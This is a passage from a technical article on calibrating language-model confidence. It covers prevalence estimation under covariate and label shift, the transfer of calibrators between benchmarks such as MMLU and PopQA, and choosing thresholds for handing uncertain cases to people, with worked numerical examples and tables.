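This assumes that both error rates are the same in the new population. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption fails under covariate shift. A model's overall error rates are averages over different kinds of text, so they change with the mix even if the error rates on each kind stay the same.

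Suppose half of the checked texts are plain and half are ironic, and 40% of each kind belong to the category. The model flags 90% of the plain texts in the category but only 50% of the ironic ones, and it wrongly flags 10% of the texts outside the category, whether plain or ironic. The overall TPR is 0.7 and the FPR is 0.1. The table shows two new populations, one in which 80% of the texts are ironic and nothing else has changed, and one with pure label shift, in which the category is half as common.

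| | Checked sample | More irony | Label shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True share | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 34% | 29.2% | 22% |
| Estimate from fixed error rates | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| Estimate from ordinary calibration | 40% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Estimate from calibration within each kind | 40% | 40% | 31.7% |

In the population with more irony, the usual correction wrongly shows a decline in the category's share, which is still 40%. Ordinary calibration, which gives every flagged text a probability of 0.82 and every other text 0.18, also gives a wrong estimate. Calibrating separately on plain and ironic texts gives the correct share, as the theorem on averages implies, though multiaccuracy would be enough. Under label shift, the fixed error rates are right and both calibrated estimates are far too high, so the analyst still has to decide which kind of shift is more plausible.

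The bias from fixed error rates grows with the shift. If every text in the new population were ironic, the estimate would fall to 26.7%. In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods also grew with the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator stayed close to the truth.

Two studies also tested multicalibration on real data. One estimated employment rates across US states from the American Community Survey, and the other used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both.

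Linder and colleagues warn that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the target populations may differ. In the example, a team couldn't correct for irony if it had checked only plain texts, or if it had checked both plain and ironic texts without recording which was which. The problem is harder in the political study because countries can differ in language, party system and style of argument, and the analyst has to guess which of these differences affect the model's errors.

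### Calibrating on one task and testing on another

Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for prompts distributed like those in the calibration set. Fedorova and colleagues tested what happens when the distribution changes. Their model, Qwen3-8B, correctly answered 83% of the questions in MMLU, 75% in the harder MMLU-Pro, and 62% and 21% in TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. For each of the 12 ordered pairs of benchmarks, they fitted the groups and corrections on the first and applied them unchanged to the second.

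The table gives Brier scores for five of the transfers. The last column is the score of a constant prediction equal to the model's accuracy on the new benchmark.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Raw confidence | Histogram binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.186 |
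| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.166 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.166 |

Correcting by topic made the scores worse than no correction in three of the 12 transfers, and histogram binning did so in five. Correcting by reasoning group improved on the raw confidence in 11. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics found in one benchmark may describe another benchmark's questions badly, whereas the question "does the reasoning express uncertainty?" means the same thing in every benchmark.

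The constant is harder to beat. Reasoning groups do so in eight transfers, topic groups in one and histogram binning in none. Finding the constant requires outcomes from the new task, but estimating it from 50 labelled answers would add at most 0.005 to the Brier score on average. For a task very different from the calibration data, labelling 50 answers could therefore help more than a sophisticated calibrator fitted on other tasks.

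Calibration transferred best between similar benchmarks. With reasoning groups, the typical error within topics was about 0.13 when a calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro was applied to MMLU, but 0.38 when one fitted on MMLU was applied to PopQA. Differences in difficulty probably explain much of this gap. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A correction that rightly lowers confidence on a hard task can therefore make calibration worse on an easy one.

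Two other studies support the same conclusion. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. After training on mathematics, its models were better calibrated on science questions and trivia than models trained to state their confidence once, but they were still clearly miscalibrated. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a model for making decisions in European languages, found that calibration error was low when pooled across tasks but differed widely between them. Within a single task, differences between languages were close to sampling noise. *Zuse* concludes that a new task needs its own calibration and that a new language on a familiar task needs less.

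That conclusion may not extend far beyond Europe. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were worse calibrated in languages with little training data and in languages unlike English.

Fedorova and colleagues fitted each calibrator on a single benchmark, so their results don't show how much pooling several tasks would help. More varied calibration data helped in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. But a calibrator fitted on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA together might still work poorly on PopQA, where the model is right far less often than on any of the three.

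### Handing over uncertain cases

Many systems answer a question if their confidence is high enough and otherwise hand it to a person or a larger model. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for handing a case over. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected penalty of 10(1 − p), so the system should answer when p is at least 0.8.

Consider 1,000 cases with three levels of confidence:

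| Confidence | Cases | Actual accuracy | Cost of answering | Cost of handing over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.95 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 0.70 | 900 | 600 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 0.65 | 1,050 | 600 |

The average confidence and the average accuracy are both 0.785, so comparing them would reveal no problem. But the system answers the 300 cases in the middle row when it should hand them over, which raises its total cost from 1,400 to 1,700. Based on its confidence scores, 65 of the 700 cases it answers should be wrong, but 110 are.

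The confidence in the bottom row is also off by 0.15, but this doesn't change the decision because 0.50 and 0.65 are both below the threshold of 0.8. An error changes a decision only if the confidence and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If no confidence level is off by more than 0.05, only cases with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.85 can be sent to the wrong place, and each mistake adds a loss of at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

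Calibration near the threshold also has to hold within groups. With a threshold of 0.7, a system would give all 87 answers about computer security, and 22 would be wrong. Handing over the 34 answers whose reasoning had gone back and forth between options would avoid 17 of those errors.

Ordinary calibration can't make that improvement, because it gives all cases with the same score the same new score. *When to Answer and When to Defer*, which concerns models that analyse and write code, notes that calibration after training often fails to improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Across the tasks and models in *Zuse*, the quality of this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of cases that the system could handle automatically.

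A threshold chosen on old data may still work after a modest change in base rates. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports that moderate label shift moved the threshold only a little in text classification experiments. A change of task can do much more damage. A system calibrated on MMLU that kept its threshold on PopQA would probably answer many questions it should hand over, because the model is right on only 21% of PopQA questions.
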